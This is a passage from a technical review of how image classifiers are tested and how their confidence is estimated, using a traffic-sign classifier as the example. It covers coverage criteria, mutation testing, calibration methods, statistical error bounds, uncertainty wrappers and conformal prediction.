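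Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, and a measure that fails to predict them might still predict ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they also tested sets of only natural images. Neither they nor Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the kit's pairwise measure, so the evidence against it is indirect. But the measure is based on the same idea as the criteria they tested, and no comparable experiment supports it.

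### Attempts to repair neuron coverage

Surprise coverage did better in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. A test image's surprise is how much its neuron outputs differ from those for the training images. The metric divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the test set reaches. In one version, coverage rose at least moderately with the share of errors for more than half of the networks. However, its results varied between networks, and engineers had little guidance on setting its parameters.

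Another repair, NLC, dates from 2023. Its inventors, Yuan and colleagues, objected that earlier criteria reduce a neuron's continuous output to a few categories and ignore the links between neurons. NLC therefore uses the variances of the neuron outputs in a layer, which measure how widely each output varies, and the covariances, which measure how pairs of outputs vary together. For a layer with m neurons:

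NLC of the layer = sum of the absolute values of all variances and covariances / m²

The network's total is the sum over its layers. In its inventors' experiments, NLC did better than the older criteria.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two images give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the tests are no worse. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any image that fails to raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the images. If +5 and −5 come first, all four images count and the final value is 62.5, but if +10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100.

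Shuffling the same test images changed the NLC value by up to 10.42%, which is large enough to matter in practice. The last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case, so the value reflected very little of the rest of the network. Since NLC has no maximum, an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

More generally, they argue that coverage and fault-finding are different properties. A test set containing only rare, difficult images may expose many faults but leave most ordinary cases untested. They recommend judging a coverage criterion by comparing its results on test sets that find many faults with its results on those that find few, using real or artificial faults.

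### Judging tests by the faults they find

Mutation testing uses artificial faults directly. Engineers make many altered copies of the network, known as mutants, for example by introducing mistakes that developers commonly make in training. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals the alteration. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) defines the resulting score:

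mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants that are not equivalent to the original

For the sign classifier, one mutant might be a network trained with a badly chosen setting. If the test images do not distinguish it from the proper network, they probably would not reveal the same mistake in the real classifier.

Kim and colleagues used mutants to check an assumption behind NLC. Its inventors had expected the original images to be a stronger test than slightly perturbed images that the network still classified as before. Of 101 mutants, the original images killed 44 and the perturbed ones killed 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the expected order.

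The main obstacle to mutation testing is the amount of computation, because every mutant has to classify a large test set and some mutants require retraining. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) reduces the work by grouping mutants that behave alike on a few images and testing one representative of each group. The resulting score is only approximate, which is true of nearly all methods for speeding up mutation testing, according to *Provably Lossless Acceleration*. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes a substitute intended to need less computation, which measures how widely the test images of each class spread out in the network's internal representation. The hypothesis is that this spread rises with the mutation score.

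A more basic problem is that artificial faults may not resemble real ones. Mutation testing assumes that the original program is nearly correct, and that tests which catch simple errors will also catch complex ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) considers these assumptions unlikely to hold in computer vision. A network that confuses two signs in low sunlight has no single wrong line of code that a mutant could imitate. I think the mutation score is still a better guide than neuron coverage, because it at least measures whether the tests detect a change in behaviour. However, a score of 80% does not mean that the tests find 80% of real faults.

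*M³-Test* (2026) evaluates test suites for systems that answer questions about images. It counts the failures a suite exposes on altered inputs whose originals the system handled correctly, without introducing artificial faults into the network. The paper justifies this approach by citing evidence that neuron coverage does not always match how effectively tests detect faults.

### Newer work on conditions and perturbations

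Counting combinations of conditions has remained more credible than counting neurons, partly because it requires no assumptions about what a neuron means. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that tests give more assurance when engineers combine measures of a network's structure with measures independent of that structure.

Scenario coverage assumes that most failures need only a few factors acting together, an assumption *TestifAI* (2026) states for combinations of perturbations. Tests of all pairs can miss a failure that needs three factors, such as a sign that becomes unreadable only when night, rain and a dirty lens coincide. *TestifAI* objects that earlier work concentrated on covering combinations and did not model how the perturbations interact.

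*WM-Cov* (2026) combines single conditions and pairs in one number for simulated driving:

coverage = α · (weighted average of single-condition coverage) + (1 − α) · (pair coverage)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The conditions include the surroundings, how road users behave and what goes wrong, because failures in automated driving often result from a combination of context and behaviour.

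Perturbations have become more realistic. A fixed list of noise types does not test what happens when a sign is half hidden behind a branch. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and Gopinath, 2026) starts from a requirement in ordinary language and uses image generators to produce realistic variations that still satisfy it. It uses the results of each round to search for features that cause failures, and reports them in terms people can understand. The quality of the test depends on the generator, because failing to recognize a generated stop sign is not an error if the image no longer looks like a stop sign.

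Aviation regulators are starting to require scenario coverage. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. To make this feasible, the paper groups related parameters and removes physically impossible combinations, much as the kit's rules exclude sunshine at night. It warns that grouping must not hide differences that matter for safety.

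EASA asks for data sets to be both complete and representative. A data set with one image for every pair of conditions is complete in the sense of k-projection coverage, but it may still contain far too few images of common conditions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore first checks whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions, adds data where they don't, and only then checks the combinations. According to the paper, new data change the mix of combinations and would invalidate an earlier check. That matters less for k-projection coverage, because adding images cannot lower it.

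## Confidence estimates checked on labelled data

Coverage and perturbation metrics describe a classifier's behaviour over a whole set of images, but a self-driving car has to act on individual classifications. It therefore needs an empirical confidence for each one, which is the fraction of correct classifications among similar labelled images.

### Counting similar cases

confident-nn, by Chris Finlay and Adam Oberman, is a small piece of research software for doing this. To apply its method to the sign classifier, an engineer would:

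1. run the classifier on labelled test images and record whether each answer was right, along with some quantity that does not depend on the label
2. sort the images by that quantity and divide them into bins of equal size
3. count the fraction of right answers in each bin
4. calculate the same quantity for a new image, find the bin it belongs to, and read off that bin's fraction

If the classifier got 495 of the 500 test images in that bin right, the new answer has an empirical confidence of 99%, whatever its softmax score.

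The main quantity in the software's examples is entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its scores p₁, p₂ and so on over the classes:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09. Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the network has already produced the scores. Another option is gradient size, which is how strongly the output changes with a small change in the image, but it needs an extra backward pass through the network. Dropout variance, which is how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, needs many extra runs.

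Counting within bins is usually called histogram binning. It requires no theory of why a network gives high scores, but it requires many labelled images. A test set of 12,000 images in 100 bins leaves 120 images per bin. If the true error rate in a bin is 0.5%, then more than half the time those 120 images will contain no errors and the estimated confidence will be 100%. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* addresses this by adding a statistical interval to each bin's count.

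The fraction of correct answers in a bin is also an average over everything in it. A bin with 99% correct answers may contain thousands of clear photographs and a few snowy ones that the classifier mostly got wrong. A photograph of a car in a snowstorm that falls in this bin would still get a confidence estimate of 99%.

### The odds ratio

Finlay and Oberman used odds to measure how much an engineer who already knows the overall accuracy can learn from a quantity such as entropy. The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one.

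Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, so its overall odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the bin with the lowest entropy it is right 99% of the time, so the odds there are 99 and the odds ratio is 99/9 = 11. In a bin with high entropy it is right only half the time. The odds there are 1 and the ratio is 1/9. This bin is informative too, since it identifies doubtful answers, so one turns the ratio upside down and counts it as 9. The expected odds ratio, or expected Bayes ratio, is the average over all bins:

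expected odds ratio = average of max(r, 1/r), where r = odds in the bin / overall odds

A value of 1 means that the quantity is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The software's worked example uses the ResNet-152 network on ImageNet. Knowing an image's entropy changes the odds of a correct top-1 answer by an average factor of 13.6, upwards or downwards. This factor, called the expected odds ratio, is 8.2 for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

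Finlay and Oberman interpret the ratio of 8.2 to mean that entropy is about eight times more valuable than the average accuracy alone. This reading is generous, because an engineer cannot tell from the ratio how accurate the classifier is, whether its softmax scores are calibrated, or how many mistakes a car could avoid.

The expected odds ratio also depends heavily on the best bins. In an example from the fourth version of their paper, three equal bins have 40%, 50% and 99% of answers right, and the ratio is 21. If the last figure rose to 99.9%, the ratio would rise to about 195, although the classifier would make only nine fewer mistakes per thousand images in that bin. A bin without any mistakes has infinite odds. The number of bins also matters. In one of that version's top-5 tests on ImageNet, the ratio for entropy was 9 with 20 bins and 32 with 100.

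### From extra quantities to the top answer

The paper went through four versions between 2019 and 2020, and its title and central claim both changed. The first version, from 2019, was about "empirical confidence estimates" and the idea that quantities such as entropy, gradient size and dropout variance could improve on a network's own confidence. The confident-nn software implements this idea. The fourth version, which Oberman and colleagues also presented at a workshop in 2020, was about "calibrated top-1 uncertainty estimates".

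The fourth version notes that existing methods try to estimate a probability for every class and are typically off by a few percentage points or more. It claims that estimating only the probability of top-1 error (that the highest-scoring class is wrong) brings calibration error below 1%.

Calibrating one probability per image is much easier than calibrating one for every class. For the sign classifier, this means one probability per image instead of 43, and all the test images can contribute to the same set of bins. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) take a similar approach in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*. They observe that many calibration methods fail when there are many classes, and replace the task with the single yes-or-no question of whether the prediction is correct.

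However, the engineer learns nothing about the alternatives. If the classifier reads a sign as an 80 km/h limit with a confidence of 97%, the remaining 3% could be for a 60 km/h limit or a stop sign, and a car might reasonably slow down for a 3% chance of a stop sign.

The results in the fourth version also weaken the case for computing elaborate extra quantities. On ImageNet, the network's own top score had an expected odds ratio of 8.87 for top-5 accuracy, compared with 8.18 for entropy. The quantities that took the most computation were the least informative. Dropout variance reached 7.81 at best, and ensemble variance, the disagreement among several separately trained networks, reached 6.13.

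Results on smaller images were less clear. For CIFAR-10, ensemble variance had by far the highest odds ratio, at 16.66, against 4.29 for entropy. But entropy had a better (lower) Brier score, at 0.033 against 0.040. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dropout variance depended strongly on the dropout probability, which sets how much of the network is switched off. Its odds ratio on CIFAR-10 was 10.39 with a probability of 0.002, but only 1.69 with 0.05.

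Oberman and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers in the most confident bins and found that all of the images were mislabelled or ambiguous, including one that involved a mix-up between a wallaby and a wombat. The error count at very high confidence therefore partly reflects mistakes in the labels. A carmaker that wants to demonstrate an error rate of one in 10,000 signs would need labels at least that accurate.

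### Measuring calibration

Counting gives an engineer a replacement for the softmax score. It can also show how wrong the score was, which is what the expected calibration error measures. Here is a small invented example with 100 sign images:

| Softmax score | Images | Average score | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 54 (90%) | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 24 (80%) | 0.05 |
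| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 4 (40%) | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram groups classifications into bins by confidence score and plots the fraction that are correct in each bin against the bin's average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here the first and last bins lie below the diagonal because their scores are too high, and the middle bin lies above it.

Weighted by each bin's share of the images, the gaps add up to:

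0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.06

This single number does not show whether scores are too high or too low, and it depends on the choice of bins. Merging the top two bins lowers the calibration error to 0.03 without any change to the classifier, because their opposite errors partly cancel. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, also warn that the measure is sensitive to small test sets. They point to the Brier score as an alternative that needs no bins. However, the Brier score also improves when the classifier becomes more accurate, so it does not measure calibration alone. A safety case that quotes a calibration error should at least state the bins and the number of images.

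### Temperature scaling and its rivals

With T as the number that divides the logits, the softmax formula under temperature scaling becomes:

score of class k = exp(yₖ/T) / (exp(y₁/T) + exp(y₂/T) + …)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a score of 0.87 when T = 1. With T = 2 the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top score falls to 0.67. With T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The best T gives the lowest average loss on the held-out images.

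Guo and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared, and often the most effective. It also works on newer networks whose confidence scores are too low. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce calibration error on ImageNet to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt's error was much higher than the Vision Transformer's before scaling, so a high raw calibration error is not a good reason to reject a network.

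More flexible methods can do better than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression fits a curve from scores to observed accuracy, requiring only that the curve never goes down, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. Both beat temperature scaling on ImageNet in Hekler and colleagues' experiments, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four sets of medical images. One possible reason is that a flexible curve can fit random variation in a small calibration set. The smallest medical set contained only 780 images.

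Training methods can also discourage extreme scores. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and spreads the difference over the other classes. For 43 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target for the correct class is about 0.951. Entropy regularisation favours scores that are spread across classes. Focal loss gives less weight to images that already have a high score for the correct class. Roschewitz and colleagues found these methods unnecessary when engineers adjust the scores after training. This helps a carmaker that has bought a finished classifier and cannot retrain it.

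### Calibration is not ranking

Calibrated scores can still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. For example, a traffic sign classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9 has zero calibration error, but its scores cannot help a car distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

If the same classifier gave 0.60 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one, a threshold between the two scores would separate right from wrong perfectly. But its calibration error would be very high. With bins narrow enough to keep the two scores apart, the answers scored 0.60 would all be right and those scored 0.55 would all be wrong, so the error would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.415.

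A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values.

Temperature scaling mainly affects calibration, but it can also change how images rank by confidence, even though each image keeps the same top class. For example, one sign might have a logit of 6 for its top class, 4 for a single rival and very low values for everything else, while another has 6 for its top class and 0 for all 42 others. Their top scores are 0.88 and 0.91 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.32 at T = 2. The order reverses because the higher temperature raises the scores of all 42 of the second sign's rivals at once.

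Some methods directly target how well confidence scores rank predictions. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduces a training loss that penalises a network when the order of its confidence scores doesn't match how often it classifies the images correctly. Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, estimate confidence from the distribution of an image's logits, without changing the network. They then calculate a threshold that selects predictions meeting a chosen level of confidence. Engineers use such thresholds in runtime monitors to reject doubtful inputs, so ranking matters most there. Calibration matters more when a car has to weigh the classifier's answer against a map or another sensor.

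### Ensembles and dropout sampling

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately, each from a different random starting point. Each network classifies the image, and the ensemble averages their scores. If three networks give a stop sign scores of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.63, and the disagreement is a warning that the classification may be wrong. The drawback is that three networks need about three times as much computation as one, both in training and in the car.

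Monte Carlo dropout imitates this without training more networks. It runs one network several times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and averages the results.

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, compared a single Vision Transformer with an ensemble of three on ImageNet:

| Measure | Single network | Ensemble | Ensemble with temperature scaling |
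|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.67% | 82.19% | 82.19% |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Error rate among the 80% of images with the highest scores | 9.81% | 8.54% | 8.49% |
| Share of images one can accept with a 5% error rate | 64.15% | 67.58% | 67.92% |

(The published table labels the calibration errors as percentages, but they look like fractions, which would make them 1% and 3%.)

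The ensemble separated right from wrong answers better, but its scores were less well calibrated until the team applied temperature scaling. Some of the improvement in the last two rows reflects the ensemble's higher accuracy. Averaging probably explains the worse calibration. When the networks disagree, averaging lowers the top score, and if the individual scores were about right, the average will be too low.

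When Lafage and colleagues classified every pixel in a collection of driving scenes, an ensemble of four networks again had a higher calibration error than a single network (1.58% compared with 0.51%) but was better at ranking its answers. They attribute the higher error to the altered images used in training. Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs had a calibration error of 1.52% and was less accurate than the single network, but it detected unfamiliar images somewhat better.

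A method that needs a lot of computation doesn't necessarily produce trustworthy scores. Test-time augmentation, which averages the answers for several altered copies of an image, reduced the Vision Transformer's accuracy to 75.12% and raised its calibration error to 0.24. A check on labelled data immediately reveals results this poor, which suggest that the alterations were unsuitable for the task.

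### What the libraries offer

Software libraries now provide most of these methods. netcal is a Python library dedicated to calibration. It takes scores and labels from any classifier, offers histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, calculates calibration errors and draws reliability diagrams. It is the current library closest in method to confident-nn.

Torch-Uncertainty covers much more, including training. Lafage and colleagues compared it with other libraries for PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks:

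| Method | Torch-Uncertainty | Lightning-UQ-Box | TorchCP | BLiTZ | Bayesian-Torch | GPyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Deep ensembles | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Monte Carlo dropout | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Bayesian networks | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gaussian processes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
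| Conformal classification | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Bayesian neural networks learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. Gaussian processes are statistical models whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data. Conformal classification gives a list of possible classes instead of one. Torch-Uncertainty's developers made the comparison, and at least one entry is doubtful because they write in the text that Bayesian-Torch offers Monte Carlo dropout.

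Outside this table, MAPIE specialises in conformal prediction, Fortuna combines conformal and Bayesian methods, and Uncertainty Baselines serves users of TensorFlow, another framework.

For an assessor, the bigger difference between the tools is in their support for measurement. Torch-Uncertainty implements 26 metrics, Lightning-UQ-Box nine, and the others in the table three or fewer. Torch-Uncertainty also supplies 27 datasets, including artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, so a team can measure calibration under distribution shift without building its own datasets. During training, it can save the version of a network that scores best on each metric, which is useful because the most accurate version is often not the best calibrated.

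Its developers admit that combining so many methods makes the library more prone to bugs. Their automated tests cover around 98% of the code, which is reassuring but does not prove that every metric is calculated correctly. A team that relies on a calibration error value computed by the library in a safety case could check it with a few lines of its own code.

### Calibration under distribution shift

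Hekler and colleagues measured calibration on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. As they degraded the images, calibration error rose in older networks, as expected, but fell in newer ones.

The newer networks' confidence scores were too low to begin with, so when corruption reduced their accuracy, it came closer to their scores. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. There the calibration error of newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The improvement was partly luck, because the loss of accuracy offset the low scores. The newer networks also made more mistakes than on the original images, even though their calibration error fell.

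Correcting the scores beforehand can destroy this accidental advantage. For the newer network EVA, for example, temperature scaling raised calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two heaviest grades of corruption. The advantage was also absent on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with mistakes for every type of network they tried. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not from the networks' design.

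*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of large pretrained networks on satellite images with simulated cloud. One network had a calibration error of 0.400 under heavy cloud, and temperature scaling on clear images left it almost unchanged at 0.403, because clear images contain no information about how cloud affects the scores. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the amount by which scores exceeded accuracy under heavy cloud, while accuracy stayed similar.

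Roschewitz and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison, training 420 networks for eight tasks. They used real changes, such as a different X-ray scanner, a different population of patients or wildlife cameras in new places, rather than artificial noise. Ensembles were among the most effective remedies. For a single network, the best strategy was to add a small number of unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures, to the calibration data. Including images that belong to none of the classes presumably makes the correction lower the confidence scores of unfamiliar images.

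For ensembles, they instead recommend leaving out the unrelated images and correcting each network's scores before averaging them. Lafage and colleagues corrected the scores after averaging, which worked well on familiar data. The two results are compatible because averaging corrected scores tends to leave them a little too low, which is a disadvantage on familiar images but helps when accuracy drops. Roschewitz and colleagues found more generally that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. Scores that are slightly too low on sunny days may be acceptable for a car that must also cope with snow.

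They also found that recent methods designed for shift were not necessarily much better than simple ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), published after that comparison, attributes excessive confidence scores to fine visual detail. Networks use this detail as a shortcut, but it tends to change under shift. Filtering out some of it during training, with a safeguard for familiar images, reduced one measure of calibration error by 40% on tissue slides. Independent tests on other kinds of images would make this result more convincing.

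### Large pretrained vision models

Many teams now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a very broad collection of images, and fine-tune it for their own task. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and others. The resulting classifiers were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, and ensembles of them were the best calibrated overall. This is good evidence for using a foundation model for the sign classifier, although none of the eight tasks involved road signs.

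The evidence is less encouraging for foundation models without fine-tuning. CLIP and SigLIP can classify an image by choosing the class whose short description, such as "a stop sign", is most similar to it. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models tend to give high scores to wrong answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), however, reports that the models' raw similarities produce scores that are nearly equal for all classes and far too low.

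Scaling can account for the difference. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three descriptions. Applying softmax directly gives the best match a score of 0.35, barely more than a third. Multiplying the same similarities by 100 first raises that score to 0.99.

Both papers offer remedies. Lin and colleagues measure how closely an image's internal features match those of known images of the same class, using as few as 10 training images per class. Their method detects errors, so it improves ranking but does not by itself supply a calibrated probability. *Bridging Domain Expertise* instead adjusts the multiplier during use, without labels, so that the foundation model's scores are about as spread out as those of a smaller network trained for the task. But the smaller network's scores tend to be too high under shift, and the adjustment may pass on some of that error.

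## Statistical guarantees for single predictions

If the classifier got 2 of the 500 labelled images in a calibration bin wrong, its observed error rate there is 0.4%. Another 500 images would probably give a slightly different rate, so an assessor will want a limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. The standard way to calculate this limit is a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

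### From a count to a bound

Suppose the classifier makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. With p = 0.05% this is 22%, so the result would be unremarkable. With p = 0.2% it is only 0.25%. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

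For n error-free cases in general, the bound is roughly 3/n.

When there are errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which the probability of making that many errors or fewer drops to 5%. For 2 errors in 500 images, one adds the probabilities of zero, one and two errors:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ + 500p(1 − p)⁴⁹⁹ + 124,750p²(1 − p)⁴⁹⁸ = 0.05

Solving this numerically for p gives 1.25% (in Python's SciPy library, with `beta.ppf(0.95, 3, 498)`). So the engineer observed an accuracy of 99.6% in this bin but can claim only 98.75% with 95% confidence.

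The bound is slightly pessimistic because its true confidence level is at least 95% and often higher. The more familiar "plus or minus" formula, which relies on the normal distribution, is unsafe for good classifiers. For a bin without errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the error rate were known to be exactly zero.

The choice of formula can change the bound considerably. Oberman and colleagues' lower bound of 96.4% for 2,500 photographs appears to come from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to many kinds of average but gives a looser bound. Their observed accuracy of 99.83% implies about four errors, for which Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of about 99.5% at the same confidence level.

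Both formulas assume independent images. In GTSRB, 3,000 images could show only 100 signs, with 30 images of each. If the classifier tends to get all the images of a sign right or all of them wrong, the evidence is closer to 100 independent cases than to 3,000, and the bound for an error-free test is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

### Bounds for calibration bins

In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Li, Lee and Bastani apply Clopper–Pearson intervals to histogram binning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their method calculates an interval for the true accuracy in each of the K bins and gives a new image the interval of its bin instead of a single number.

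With 20 bins, 95% intervals would be too weak, since on average one of the 20 could be wrong. Park and colleagues instead choose a failure probability δ for the whole set of intervals and allow each of the K bins only δ/K, which is 0.05% for δ = 1% and 20 bins. All the intervals are then correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The smaller failure probability per bin widens the intervals. For the bin with 2 errors in 500, the lower limit on accuracy falls from 98.75% to about 97.5%.

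A test of the method on ImageNet with the ResNet-101 network used 20,000 images for calibration and 10,000 for testing. The intervals contained the observed test accuracy in all 20 bins. Ordinary histogram binning was already well calibrated on average, with a calibration error of 0.99%, compared with 1.66% for temperature scaling and 4.79% for the raw softmax scores. The intervals add a limit on how wrong each bin's estimate could be.

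Park and colleagues then used the bounds to make the network faster. They added an early exit a quarter of the way through, where the network could stop if its confidence was high enough. They allowed the exit to add at most 2 percentage points to the full network's error rate of 22.32%, for a limit of 24.32%. With a threshold based on the bounds, the error rate was 23.26% and the network needed 32% fewer arithmetic operations. With a threshold based on plain histogram binning, the network was faster still, but its error rate was 24.54%, which is 0.22 points over the limit. On 10,000 images, that excess could be chance, but the simpler methods often exceeded the limit at other settings too.

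A second experiment used a robot in a simulated home. Its navigation network avoided collisions in only about 30% of runs, so a second network predicted from the camera image whether the robot could still stop safely. With a threshold derived from the bounds, the robot stayed within the permitted collision rate of 10% but reached its goal less often. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it exceeded that rate. Plain histogram binning did about as well as the bounds, so the main benefit of the bounds in this experiment was their guarantee, which applies to the simulator and not to a real home.

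### Bounds for rain, darkness and dirty lenses

A snowy photograph in a bin of mostly clear ones still gets a bound that suits clear weather. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed grouping images by the conditions in which the camera took them. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that treats the classifier as a black box and estimates the probability that its answer is wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how engineers build one:

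1. List the conditions that could affect the image, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one. For rain this could be a rain sensor or another network.
2. Run the classifier on labelled images and let an algorithm build a decision tree, a series of questions about the conditions that separates situations with many errors from those with few.
3. Send a second set of labelled images, representative of actual use, through the tree and count the errors in each leaf, as the end points of the tree are called.
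4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf at the chosen confidence level.

While driving, the car measures the conditions, follows the tree to a leaf and reads off the bound. If the leaf for dry daylight had 2 errors in 500 images, its bound at 95% confidence would be the 1.25% calculated earlier. An expert can read the tree and check whether it makes sense, for example whether heavier rain leads to a higher bound.

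The wrapper also estimates the probability that the car is outside the area the classifier was built for, for instance by checking whether its GPS position is in Germany. Kläs and Sembach have no representative data for other places, so they assume that the classifier is always wrong there. If the leaf's bound is 2% and the car has a 5% chance of being outside the area, the combined figure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%.

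*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* tests uncertainty wrappers on GTSRB traffic-sign images with artificial bad weather added. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the pictures of a sign as the car approached reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth picture.

Errors in a series of pictures tend to occur together because the same fog or dirt affects every picture. Estimating the uncertainty of such a vote by multiplying the individual error probabilities ignores this. For three pictures with a 5% chance of error each, it would give 0.0125%. In the experiment, this method underestimated the error rate far more than any other. The wrapper instead gives the tree extra information about the series, mainly how many earlier answers agree with the current one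 and how certain they were. For 65.9% of cases, this produced an upper bound of 0.72% on the uncertainty at a confidence level of 99.9%. The single-image wrapper reached its lowest bound for only about half as many cases, and that bound was more than twice as high.

The 0.72% is probably too optimistic. The calibration images show only 392 physical signs, each in 28 simulated situations with ten pictures per situation, and the study describes no adjustment for this repetition in its bounds. If each sign were counted once, the bound at that confidence level would be about 1.7% even with no errors. The simulated situations add some variety, so the right figure presumably lies between the two.

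The 99.9% confidence also applies to each leaf separately. The tree in the study could have up to 256 leaves, so the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 26%. Dividing the failure probability among the leaves, as Park and colleagues do with bins, would solve this but raise every bound.

Trees also produce abrupt jumps in the estimated uncertainty, although these don't make the bounds invalid. In a pedestrian detector, for example, the estimate may change sharply when a person's distance goes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, even though the image is almost the same. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives in a driving simulator. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and took longer to run than a single tree.

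### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a list of classes that contains the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 95%. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), it works with any pre-trained model, and its guarantee holds for finite samples without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution.

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled images that the network did not see in training. With 999 of them and a permitted error rate of 5%, an engineer would:

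1. calculate a nonconformity score for each image, for example 1 minus the softmax score of the right class
2. sort the 999 nonconformity scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold
3. calculate the same quantity for every class of a new image, and return all classes at or below the threshold

If the threshold is 0.93, the list includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.07. A clear stop sign with a score of 0.99 gives a list with one entry. A blurred speed limit sign with scores of 0.62 for 80 km/h, 0.30 for 60 km/h and 0.05 for 50 km/h gives a list with two. The car could then obey the lower of the two limits until it gets a clearer image.

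The 950th score is the right one because of a simple argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its nonconformity score for the right class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 950/1,000, and in that case the list includes the right class. In general, for n calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is:

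P(the list contains the right class) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the softmax scores are not calibrated. However, a poor classifier produces long lists of possible classes, and with 43 classes, a long list is of little use in a car.

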